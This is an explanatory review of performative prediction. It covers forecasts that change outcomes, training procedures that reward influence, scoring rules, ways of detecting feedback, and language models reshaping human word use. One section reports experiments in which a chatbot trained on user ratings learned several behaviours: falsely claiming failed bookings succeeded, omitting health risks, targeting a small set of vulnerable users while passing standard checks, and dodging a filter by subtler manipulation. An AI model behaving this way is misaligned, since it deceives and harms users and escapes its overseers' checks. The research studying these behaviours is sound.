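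In Perdomo's coin-tossing example, no single forecast was honest. In this example, retraining easily finds the honest forecast, and the paper would abandon it only if it chose forecasts by their score.

### Which kinds of training reward influence

Training a model on a fixed set of records does not reward it for influencing people. The festivals in the records have already sold out or failed to, and the model's forecasts during training cannot change that. The basic training of language models on existing text works this way. Ordinary retraining does too, because each round treats the latest data as fixed, even though the previous model helped to produce it.

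The reward appears when an organisation compares models by how well they do after deployment. Many companies run A/B tests, in which different groups of customers get different versions of a product and the company keeps the version that does better. Suppose the newspaper forecasts 50% in some cities and 90% in others. Where it forecasts 90%, festivals sell out 74% of the time and the average error is 0.218, compared with 0.25 elsewhere. The paper keeps the second version, although its forecasts are 16 points too high. Nobody at the paper needs to have wanted to influence anyone. (If both versions had covered the same festivals for the same readers, they would have faced the same results, and the comparison would not have rewarded influence.)

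Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and error towards whatever earns more reward, can have the same effect when the reward comes from users' responses. Kehrenberg and colleagues compare finding a performatively optimal model to a bandit problem, in which a gambler can find out which slot machine pays best only by playing them. An organisation likewise has to deploy different models to learn how people respond to each.

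*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between a system having an incentive to influence people and learning to act on it. The incentive is present whenever influencing people would improve the system's performance. It is hidden if training would not teach the system to act on it. The paper adds that a system can still change people by accident when the incentive is hidden.

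The researchers built two small tests to see which procedures keep the incentive hidden. In one, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. The program can accept a worse score now for an easier task later. In the other test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, while cooperating adds a whole point to the next one. The researchers set the agent to value only the current round, so it should defect.

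Programs trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes their settings. With large populations, the programs often failed the tests, even though the researchers had not changed what counted as a good score. Copies that had made their own task easier had higher scores at selection time, so they were kept.

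Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, could fail even without selection. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. It tended to repeat its last move, so most of its cooperation came right after another cooperative move, when either choice earns one point more. This made cooperating look about as good as defecting.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each copy to a different environment at every step, so that whichever copy came next got the benefit of an easier task. With this "context swapping", results in both tests were close to those of ordinary training, though cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with small populations and frequent selection.

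They also simulated a news site, where showing a reader an article increased her interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw came back less often. The recommender's task was to predict clicks. Population-based training made it accurate sooner, but also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, it caused more change above 60% accuracy and less below. Context swapping did not work well on the news site. The simulation cannot show how much real recommendations change people, because its rules guaranteed that recommendations would change readers. It does show that changing only the training procedure, while keeping the same measure of accuracy, can increase the amount of change.

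### Recommenders and chatbots that learn from responses

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose tastes shifted in response to what they saw. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, which made them easier to predict and raised their engagement. The paper compared a system that maximised immediate engagement with a reinforcement learning system that maximised engagement over a longer period.

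They scored the items each user chose by her tastes at the time, by the tastes she started with, and by the tastes she would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They also trained a version of the long-term system whose reward included all three scores.

| Tastes used to score the chosen items | Short-term system | Long-term system | Long-term system rewarded on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
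| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term system achieved 31% more engagement than the short-term one, but its content had no value when judged by users' initial tastes. The short-term system also changed people's tastes, though less. Rewarding all three scores largely prevented the shift but reduced engagement by 30% relative to the long-term system. A commercial platform might consider that a large loss, although the paper calls it slight.

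The simulation rewarded engagement, which favoured predictable users only because the researchers designed it that way. They acknowledge choosing a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change preferences. Random recommendations are also a debatable stand-in for how someone's tastes would develop if left alone.

Carroll and colleagues also tested whether a platform could detect the problem before deployment, using a model of users trained on records of their past choices. The model ranked the systems in the right order but overestimated the long-term system's total across the three scores, estimating 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33.

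A chatbot can influence the person rating it within a single conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. This rewarded approval rather than accuracy, but the ratings likewise came after users had reacted.

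In one setting, a ticket-booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel. In another, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and then rated the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. The second setting is more like steering, because the chatbot earned better ratings by changing what users did.

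The researchers also varied the share of users who would reward harmful encouragement in therapy-like conversations. Even when the share was only 2%, the chatbot learned to recognise these users from cues in their background and encouraged them, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original.

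Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations with a second language model helped in some settings. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

All the users in these experiments were language models, and the researchers call the setting with harmful advice unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. They tried rewarding results over as many as ten steps, but training became unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm than one or two steps. They cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead real people about factual and coding questions.

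### Can a better scoring rule restore honesty?

Statisticians use strictly proper scoring rules to reward honest forecasts. A scoring rule awards points based on the forecaster's stated probabilities and what then happens. It is strictly proper if she expects the most points only when she states exactly what she believes. Two examples are negative squared error and the logarithmic score that developers use to train language models. The guarantee that honesty earns the highest expected score assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome.

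*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that every strictly proper scoring rule can fail to incentivize an honest forecast when the forecast affects the outcome, even if its influence is weak enough that only one honest forecast exists.

In a variant of the festival example, the chance of selling out is 0.28 + 0.6p, where p is the forecast. The honest forecast is then 70%, with an error of 0.21. Raising the forecast to 80% raises the chance to 76%. The forecast is now four points too high, which adds only 0.0016 to the error because the gap is squared. But the event has also become more predictable, which reduces the error by 0.0276. Near an honest forecast, a small misstatement adds much less error than steering the outcome removes. The researchers show that, under fairly mild assumptions about how people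 respond, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it is 0% or 100%.

When forecasts are scored by squared error and there are two possible outcomes, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the truth is at most half the strength of the influence. For example, if each ten-point rise in the forecast moves the outcome's probability by four points, the gap can reach 20 points. The researchers also generated 948 random examples with five possible outcomes. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring list of probabilities and the true one averaged 0.10, and it was above 0.138 in a quarter of the examples.

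Sometimes several different forecasts would be honest, because publishing any one of them would make the chance of the event match it. In the researchers' example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be honest, with expected squared errors of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. By their formula, a forecast of 100% would raise the chance of a run to 94.6% and have an error of only 0.054, lower than all three. Squared error depends only on how predictable the outcome is and how close the forecast is to its actual probability, so a forecaster trying to get the best score would publish the 100% forecast and make a run almost certain.

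Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on how strongly the forecast influences the outcome can choose a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as she likes. The rule raises the stakes exponentially as the probability rises, so that even a small misstatement loses more score than steering can gain. In their illustration, this could mean paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. They prove that any rule that works must have stakes this uneven. The rule also favours some honest forecasts over others, since the highest or the lowest of them will score best. For three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee a nearly honest forecast, and when the influence is weak, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to it.

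Changing the procedure is more promising. Retraining leads to honest forecasts under suitable conditions because each round treats the outcome as fixed. Prediction markets come close to honest forecasts if no single trader has much weight. Neither method uses scores to choose among honest forecasts. In the bank example, retraining ends at 10% from any starting forecast below 60% and at 90% from any above it. Both final forecasts are honest, but the bank's survival may depend on the newspaper's first forecast.

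A decision-maker may ask a forecaster what would happen under each of several actions and then choose one. If the forecaster works alone and is scored only on the chosen action, it can gain by making the less predictable actions sound bad. To fix this, *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes having several forecasters compete in a zero-sum contest, where one can gain only what the others lose. A forecaster then gains nothing by making the outcome easier to predict if this helps them all equally. An earlier solution was for the decision-maker to occasionally choose at random, giving every action some chance. But if some actions are very unlikely, training a model this way takes an enormous amount of data.

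### The Predict-O-Matic and the unread forecast

The AI researcher Abram Demski wrote a short story about these problems, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), in which a machine meant only to maximise accuracy ends up interfering with the world. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* quotes a concern raised in the story, that "If it says stocks will rise, they'll rise." Other concerns are that the machine will nudge people towards being more predictable and that, if people can bet on its forecasts, someone could profit by secretly causing an event that nobody else expects.

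A machine like this could make self-fulfilling forecasts without any reward for influence. If its forecasts usually came true in its training history, it may learn this pattern and use it in the next forecast. The later essay *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* argues that the machine would not need a detailed model of itself. A rough, outside view could be enough, such as a model of the world in which very good predictors exist and people act on their forecasts. But without a reward for influence, the machine would have no tendency to pick the forecast that makes the world most predictable. Which forecast came true could depend on the machine's history, as in the bank example.

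Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke raised the concern about AI forecasters in 2017, and Armstrong proposed a way to remove the reward for changing people. A random device occasionally hides the forecast from everyone until the outcome is known, and the system receives a score only on those occasions. When people read the forecast, the system gets the same reward whatever the forecast is, so influencing them cannot increase its reward. Oesterheld and colleagues describe the system as predicting counterfactual worlds that it cannot influence.

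The disadvantage is that these forecasts describe what would happen if nobody read them. Under Armstrong's scheme, the traffic service would forecast 65%, the share of drivers who would cross its bridge without a forecast. Drivers who read this would avoid the bridge, so only 41% would cross. But this kind of forecast may be more useful to a hospital, because a doctor deciding whether to arrange follow-up care wants to know what would happen without that care.

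The scheme also needs a lot of data. If the device hides one forecast in a hundred, a system that makes one forecast a year will be scored about once a century. Hiding forecasts more often would produce scores faster, but it would leave more people without information they could have used, such as a flood warning. Each hidden forecast also has to stay hidden from anyone who could affect the outcome, which may be difficult if the outcome is years away.

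### How accuracy earns influence

Forecasters can gain influence without being rewarded for it, because people listen to those who have been right before. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2024) models people who compare each public forecast with their own expectations and trust whichever has predicted better. Suppose someone starts with 50% trust in a forecaster, and her neighbour then does something to which the forecaster gave a 90% chance and she gave 50%. By Bayes' rule, her trust rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. After three such successes, it is 85%. The more she trusts the forecasts, the more they affect what she does.

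The people in the model play a game in which a group avoids the risk of a disaster only if enough members contribute money. Suppose a group has ten members and needs five contributions, and every member fully trusts a forecast of who will contribute. A member contributes only if she expects exactly four others to contribute, since otherwise her money would be unnecessary or insufficient. If the forecast names five contributors, those five contribute, the other five do not, and the group avoids the risk.

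If the forecast is seven contributors, everyone thinks their own money isn't needed, and nobody contributes. After retraining, the forecast is zero contributors. Everyone then sees that one contribution would be useless, so nobody contributes and the forecast stays correct. In this example, every starting forecast except exactly five contributors ends this way. Góis and colleagues prove more generally that when everyone belongs to the same group, retraining for accuracy is very likely to end with too few contributors. Forecasts of five contributors and of none are equally accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the better result.

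They also trained a forecaster to increase cooperation, which made people better off but made the forecasts somewhat less accurate. People stop believing a forecaster that is often wrong, and this limits how far it can influence them, whether it is trained to increase cooperation or exaggerates to get a better score.

Trust can also affect whether exaggeration improves the score. Suppose only half of the festival readers believe the newspaper and the rest behave as if the forecast were always 50%. The chance of selling out is then 0.35 + 0.3p. An honest forecast of 50% still has an error of 0.25, but a forecast of 100% now has an error of 0.35, so honesty scores best. Once more than five in six readers believe the newspaper, a forecast of 100% scores better than an honest one. A new newspaper seeking the best score would therefore start with honest forecasts, which could build enough trust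 for exaggerated ones to score better.

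## How can one tell whether a prediction changed the outcome?

If a newspaper's festival forecasts keep coming true, the paper may be a good judge of festivals, or its readers may be buying tickets because of what it printed. The forecasts and results could be identical in both cases, so accuracy alone can't show whether the forecasts changed the outcome.

Suppose a bank's model gives each of 100 borrowers an 80% chance of default. The table shows invented figures for how many would default if loan officers saw the scores and if they did not.

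| What the score does | Defaults without the score | Defaults with the score | Effect of releasing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees defaults and changes nothing | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Leads officers to charge more, which causes defaults | 50 | 80 | +30 |
| Leads officers to offer help, which prevents defaults | 80 | 50 | −30 |

Once the bank releases the scores, it can observe only the "with the score" column. It would see 80 defaults, and the score would look perfectly calibrated, whether the score changed nothing or caused 30 of those defaults. If officers offered help, the score would look badly wrong, even though it correctly predicted what would have happened without help.

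Hospitals can face the same problem. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, consider a score for readmission risk. If clinicians arrange follow-up appointments for high-risk patients, fewer of those patients return, and the score appears less accurate than it is. The score can also appear more accurate than it is, because a hospital may be more willing to readmit an emergency patient whom the score had labelled high-risk.

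Retraining can make this worse. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) discusses scores meant to prompt action that prevents the predicted outcome, such as warnings about intensive-care patients. As in the school example, a model retrained on the bank's 50 defaults would underestimate the risk, and officers might stop helping.

A difference in outcomes between people who got high scores and people who got low ones does not show that the prediction changed anything. A good model separates people who already differ, so their outcomes would differ even if nobody had seen the scores. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) warn in *Actions Have Consequences* that comparing these groups will often detect influence where there is none.

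### Experiments with scores

The most direct test is to withhold the score for a random selection of people and release it for the rest. Random selection makes the two groups similar on average, so a large enough difference in their outcomes is evidence that releasing the score had an effect.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. The Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial. Court staff gave the judge the score only when the case number was even. In the first 1,891 cases, the judge released 74% of people without cash bail when the score was available and 75% when it was not. About 27% and 28% respectively went on to new criminal activity. The final report, which Danser, Greiner and colleagues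 summarise in *Abbreviated Dane County A2JLab PSA DMF Summary Report*, found that the score moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations, with no corresponding change in new crime or missed court dates.

This design estimates the average effect of giving these officials this score. An average near zero can hide opposite effects on different people. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes defendants for whom cash bail would prevent a rearrest from those for whom it would cause one. If a score led the judge to require cash bail from equal numbers of both, total rearrests would not change. In the Dane County trial, the same judge also handled cases with and without scores. If seeing scores in some cases had changed how the judge thought about the others, the trial would have understated the effect.

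Withholding a score does not show what a different score would have done. To find out, Gower-Winter and Krempl propose assigning predictions by coin toss and comparing the outcomes. Their formula for the number of people needed in each group is equivalent to

N = 3.84 × 2m(1 − m) / d²,

where m is the average of the two groups' outcome rates and d is the difference between them. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 190 people per group, while a rise from 50% to 51% takes about 19,200. Even these numbers are optimistic. At that size the expected difference only just reaches statistical significance, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes roughly twice as many people.

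The researchers tried their method on data from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They used position as a stand-in for a prediction. Position had a detectable effect on clicks in the men's data but not in the women's. The effect in the men's data was so small that the method detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000. The paper suggests that position may not matter for women, but an effect too small to detect would give the same result.

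An organisation that cannot switch its predictions off can test for feedback by adding a little random noise to them. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a search engine that predicts which results are news. It features those results, which then get more clicks, and the clicks raise the model's later predictions that they are news. Suppose engineers add two points to the predictions for a random half of the results and subtract two from the rest. If the next predictions average one point higher for the raised half than for the others, a four-point difference has caused a one-point difference, so the feedback strength is 0.25.

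The engineers must record the noise they add to each prediction and release only the altered prediction. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) stresses that other engineering teams should never receive the original number, since their systems could then respond to it. Doubling the size of the noise improves the precision of the estimate as much as collecting four times as much data, but small amounts of noise reveal only the effects of small changes. Wager and colleagues tested the method by artificially adding feedback to a search engine's past records, and they recovered the approximate shape of that feedback. Their pilot did not establish that the live system had feedback.

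### Just above and just below the threshold

Some organisations act only on scores below a fixed threshold, as in the school example, which lets researchers compare people just on either side of it. If 56% of pupils just below the threshold graduate and 51% of those just above it do, the extra help has probably raised graduation by about five percentage points, because the two groups are otherwise much alike. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design, and they usually fit a trend on each side and measure the gap between the two at the threshold. Researchers used this design to study Wisconsin's dropout warning system.

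The comparison fails if counsellors can nudge a favourite pupil's score below the line, or if another programme uses the same threshold. It also provides little evidence about a pupil with a 10% chance, who may respond to help differently than one near 50%. The comparison also needs a sudden change in treatment at the threshold. If counsellors gave steadily more attention as the predicted chance fell, the forecasts could affect every pupil without producing any gap at 50%.

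### Predicting from predictions

Many organisations have neither run an experiment nor set a threshold, but they have records of the people they scored. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) examine when such records are enough to tell whether a prediction changed the outcome. They train a second model to predict the outcome from a person's characteristics and the prediction that person received. If this model can separate the prediction's effect from that of the characteristics, it can estimate the outcome under a different prediction.

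The difficulty is that most predictions are calculated entirely from those same characteristics. Suppose a bank forecasts a borrower's chance of default as two percentage points for every £1,000 owed. A borrower who owes £20,000 gets a forecast of 40%, and 40% of such borrowers do default. At least three explanations fit the bank's records perfectly.

| Explanation of the default rate | Forecast of 40% | Forecast cut to 0% |
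|---|---|---|
| Debt plus half the forecast | 40% | 20% |
| Twice the debt, with no effect from the forecast | 40% | 40% |
| The forecast alone | 40% | 0% |

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that if a prediction is a fixed function of the recorded characteristics, nobody can identify its effect without further assumptions. For example, if everyone who owes £20,000 has the same forecast, more data of the same kind would not help separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the debt. They then give three conditions under which the effect of a prediction can be identified.

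One way to tell is to compare cases where the predictions differ at random. If a bank adds noise to its default forecasts, perhaps to protect privacy, borrowers with the same debt get different forecasts, and the bank can compare how often they default. This works only within the range of the noise. If the noise moves forecasts by at most five percentage points, the bank cannot tell from its records what would happen if a 40% forecast fell to zero. Full randomisation would mean setting interest rates at random, which researchers say lending regulations rule out.

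It is also possible to detect a prediction's effect when the prediction model is more complicated than the direct relationship between characteristics and outcomes. Suppose debt directly affects the default rate in a straight line, but the bank's forecast curves upwards as debt rises. Any curve in the default rate must then come from the forecast. If the default rate curves half as much as the forecast, each extra percentage point in the forecast adds half a percentage point to the default rate. This estimate depends heavily on the straight-line assumption, because if the direct effect of debt also curves, the analysis will wrongly attribute some of that curve to the forecast.

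The last condition is that predictions fall into categories, such as "high risk" and "low risk", while everything else changes smoothly. A jump in outcomes at the boundary is then due to the label, as in the school example. The researchers can extend the result to people far from the boundary only by assuming that the label adds the same amount to everyone's outcome.

The test used census records with simulated effects added. When the forecast was a fixed linear function of the characteristics, including it made the second model worse at predicting outcomes under a new forecasting model. When the forecast was noisy, more complicated or rounded, the second model did about as well as one trained directly on data from the new forecasting model. The method therefore works when its conditions hold, but the simulations cannot show whether a real bank meets them. It also assumes that predictions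 do not change people's characteristics, which would be false if borrowers paid off debt to improve their scores.

### Comparing a system with its own past

A platform that retrains its model can also look for influence in the sequence of predictions. In the earlier watch-time example, Hardt's method used predictions of 0, 4 and 6 minutes to calculate a feedback strength of 0.5, because the second change was half the first. The method works only if nothing else changes between rounds. The same three predictions could arise if the video's position on the page had no effect and its appeal rose from 4 minutes to 6 for an unrelated reason.

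This comparison also needs predictions that are still changing. Once they have settled at 8 minutes, there are no changes to compare, and shortly before that the changes are so small that sampling error can obscure them. The platform could create a new change by deploying a prediction of 6 minutes. If average watch time then fell from 8 minutes to 7, the two-minute cut in the prediction would have caused a one-minute fall in watch time, again a ratio of 0.5. Making such cuts for a random selection of videos would also guard against mistaking unrelated changes in the videos' appeal for an effect of the prediction.

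When a system reaches everyone at once, such as a traffic service that launches across a whole city, there are no local drivers without it to serve as a comparison. Researchers can instead use a synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of similar places. Suppose that, for two years before the launch, traffic on the city's bridge closely followed a mix of 60% of the traffic on a bridge in city A and 40% of the traffic on one in city B. After the launch, those bridges carry 50,000 and 40,000 cars a day, so the expected figure for the city's bridge is 46,000. If the real figure is 41,000, the estimated effect is a fall of 5,000 cars a day.

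To judge whether chance could explain the gap, researchers repeat the calculation for cities that had no launch. If they often find gaps of 5,000 there too, the evidence is weak. The estimate will be wrong if a new railway opened in the same month, or if drivers in city A began using similar forecasts. Researchers have used synthetic controls to test whether podcast speakers picked up words that ChatGPT uses unusually often.

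### When one person's prediction affects someone else

Suppose the traffic service tells 100 randomly chosen drivers, out of 10,000, that the bridge is clear. They take it and save ten minutes each, because a few extra cars make no difference. If the service told all 10,000, the bridge would jam and the journey would take longer than before. The experiment correctly measured the effect on one driver, but it would be wrong to assume the same effect if every driver were told.

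Statisticians use the term "interference" when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that changing one person's prediction is then not equivalent to deploying a new model for the whole population.

Interference can also hide an effect. Suppose everyone in an office uses a certain word twice a week, and then half of them get a chatbot that uses it often. Those with the chatbot start using the word six times a week, and their colleagues pick it up from them and use it five times. The difference between the groups is only one use a week, although the chatbot has added four uses a week in the first group and three in the second.

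When a platform tests two recommendation systems side by side, each may learn from clicks that the other produced. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) gives the example of a new system that promotes recent posts. Its users generate data about those posts, and the old system trains on that data too, so the old system no longer behaves as it would alone. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that this problem affected the results of a large test on a global platform. Keeping the two systems' data separate reduces the bias but leaves each system with less to learn from.

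Researchers can reduce interference between people by randomising whole cities or offices, but this leaves far fewer units to compare, so small effects are harder to detect. Results for an app's current users may also not carry over to other people. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study a worst case in which predictions come true in the sample while the wider population makes them false.

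### What to record

Most of these methods are impossible if nobody saved the predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that standard research datasets rarely include them. For each person, an organisation would need to keep:

- the prediction as released, including any rounding or noise, and the version of the model that produced it;
- the information the model used, as it stood at the time;
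- who or what received the prediction, and when;
- any random assignment and its odds, or the threshold in force;
- what the recipient did in response;
- the outcome, its date and how the organisation measured it.

How officials respond to a score matters because outcomes can be the same whether they ignore it or it leads them to order a treatment that doesn't work. It also helps to know what else the officials saw. For a later trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Utah, Imai, Shin and colleagues obtained the police statements and other material available to judges, so they could compare cases that had looked alike at the time of the decision.

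To study interference, the organisation also needs to know which people could have affected one another, such as drivers on the same road or pupils in the same class. If it wants a group that never received predictions, it has to set that group aside before launch.

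## Is a language model predicting human language or producing it?

Developers first train a language model on text that people have already written. At each position, the model receives the text so far and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the token the writer actually used more probable. The usual penalty is the log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. For example, a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 5% gives a loss of 3.0.

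At this stage the model only predicts. People finished writing the novels and forum posts before training began, so the model's probabilities can't change the text.

A chatbot applies the same calculation to a text that has no next word yet. The software uses the model's probabilities to pick a word, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Suppose the model gives "begin" a probability of 60% and "start" 40%. For a page from an archive, these figures are a forecast of which word the author used. No author has chosen the next word in a chatbot's reply, and the 60% can become the chance that a reader sees "begin".

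### From probabilities to words

The software can pick words in several ways. Sampling draws each word with the probability the model gave it, so if the model gave "begin" a probability of 60%, that word appears 60% of the time over many replies. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely word, so a less likely alternative such as "start" never appears.

Most chatbots use something in between. A common setting called temperature raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. The split between "begin" and "start" becomes 62 to 38 at a temperature of 0.8, and 69 to 31 at 0.5. Developers can also shorten the list, for example by keeping only the most likely words that together make up 95% of the probability.

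Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable word, is the best method for guessing what a human writer put next. Sampling instead picks each word as often as its probability indicates. If a model's perfectly calibrated probabilities are 60% for "begin" and 40% for one other word, greedy decoding is right 60% of the time and sampling only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). But only sampling produces text with the same mix of words as human writing.

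### What an accurate sampler would change

If a model's probabilities matched human usage exactly and a chatbot sampled from them faithfully, people would meet each word as often in the chatbot's text as in human text. Copying from the chatbot would then leave average usage unchanged.

Suppose people write "begin" 60% of the time and "start" 40%. In each round, they take 10% of their usage from a chatbot and 90% from their old habits, and developers then retrain the model on the new usage. With faithful sampling, the chatbot also writes "begin" 60% of the time, so people's usage stays the same. With greedy decoding, the chatbot always writes "begin", so people's use of the word rises to 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 100%, or 64%, after one round and 67.6% after two.

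| Share of "begin" in human writing | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful sampling | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 60% | 60.9% | 61.9% | 63.0% |
| Always the commoner word | 60% | 64% | 67.6% | 70.8% |

After ten rounds of greedy decoding, the share is 86%. In all three rows, the model's probabilities are accurate at the start of every round, so the shift comes entirely from how the software chooses words from them.

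*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves a version of this for simple models that learn word frequencies from a collection of text and then write part of the next collection. Each word's expected frequency stays the same from one generation to the next, but its actual frequency drifts because a finite sample rarely matches the model's probabilities exactly. Geneticists use the same mathematics to describe how a rare gene can disappear from a small population by chance.

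Rare words are the most likely to be lost. A word with frequency p is missing from a sample of M words with probability (1 − p)^M. A word that people use once per 100,000 words has a 37% chance of being missing from a sample of 100,000 words, but less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being missing from a sample of a million. If generated text replaces all the older text, a missing word never comes back. Drift is therefore a small threat to common words in a body of text as large as the web. It matters more for unusual phrases, which are much rarer than the words in them. Riis shows that when a model loses the longer contexts it needs to reproduce a distinctive phrase, it falls back on shorter ones, and the text becomes more generic.

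A chatbot that accurately matches average usage can still change how individuals write. Suppose half of all writers use "begin" 90% of the time, the other half use it 30% of the time, and a chatbot uses it at the average rate of 60%. If each group moves a tenth of the way toward the chatbot's rate in one round, the first group falls to 87% and the second rises to 33%. The average is still 60%, but the two groups have become more alike.

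*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models the long-run result when writers also keep a lasting preference for their own style. If each writer gives weight λ to the shared model and 1 − λ to her own preferred style, the difference between any two writers settles at 1 − λ times the difference between their preferred styles. If λ is one half, the 60-point gap between the groups would shrink to 30 points. Retraining the shared model on what people write changes the style they converge towards but not how far apart they end up.

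Separate models for each writer preserve more variety. The gap settles at 40 points if half of the feedback that updates each model comes from its own user and half from the whole population, and it stays at the full 60 points if all of the feedback comes from the user. So whether an accurate sampler makes people more alike depends on whose usage it samples. These are mathematical results, and nobody has measured λ for real writers.

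### What word frequencies leave out

A chatbot can match human word frequencies perfectly and still change what a reader believes or does. Human writers persuade one another with ordinary words, and a faithful imitation of a persuasive letter may be just as persuasive. The accurate-sampler argument covers only how often people use words, so it can't establish whether a reader takes a chatbot's advice.

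It also assumes that generated text has the same mix of emails, stories and reports as human text. Suppose "regards" makes up 1,000 of every million words in emails and 10 of every million in everything else. If chatbots make emails so easy to write that they grow from 10% to 20% of what people read, the overall rate of "regards" rises from 109 to 208 per million, even when the model matches human usage in every email.

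People also choose which generated text to publish. Riis separates this selection from drift and finds that its effect depends on how people choose. If they publish whatever the model writes, the collection of published text loses the structure that a model with a longer memory could have used. If they favour correct or original text, some of that structure can persist indefinitely.

### How real chatbots depart from human usage

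A model that assigns accurate probabilities to the next word may not generate long texts accurately. During training it always continues human writing, but as a chatbot it continues its own. If it picks a very unusual word, its next probabilities depend on a context that was rare in training, which can lead to more odd choices.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested models with up to about 70 billion parameters, comparing each model's average uncertainty about the next word in its own text with its log loss on human text. The two should be equal, but uncertainty rose as the generated text got longer, while the loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. On encyclopedia articles and stories, the gap was only slightly smaller in larger models. At about that rate of improvement, cutting the gap tenfold would take ten billion times as much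 data.

Lower temperatures and truncation keep long texts coherent by removing variety. Cao and colleagues found the same trade-off in instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The tuning left some of the largest models with too little uncertainty instead of too much. They also proved that a procedure could in principle fix the problem without losing variety by accounting for how uncertain the text would become after each possible word, but it is impractical to run.

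*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, a 2025 comparison with human writing, offers a rough test of the decoding method by itself because it includes the same model at two temperatures. GPT-3.5-turbo did very well at a temperature of 1 when simply continuing texts, but came second to last at a temperature of 0 (greedy decoding).

Training on human preferences changes the probabilities themselves. People compare two replies, and the training makes replies like the preferred one more likely. The target is no longer the word a human writer would have used but the reply that raters will like. (This is also where a reward for steering can enter, as in the experiments with simulated users.)

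*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared two versions of Meta's small Llama 3.2 model, one from before this further training and one from after it. Both continued the same 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The adjective "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the earlier version's text and 51.4 times in the later version's, but the first figure represents only one or two occurrences, so the exact ratio means little. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 per million. The later version used 814 words significantly more than the earlier one did, and it used 813 of those significantly more than the people who wrote the abstracts did.

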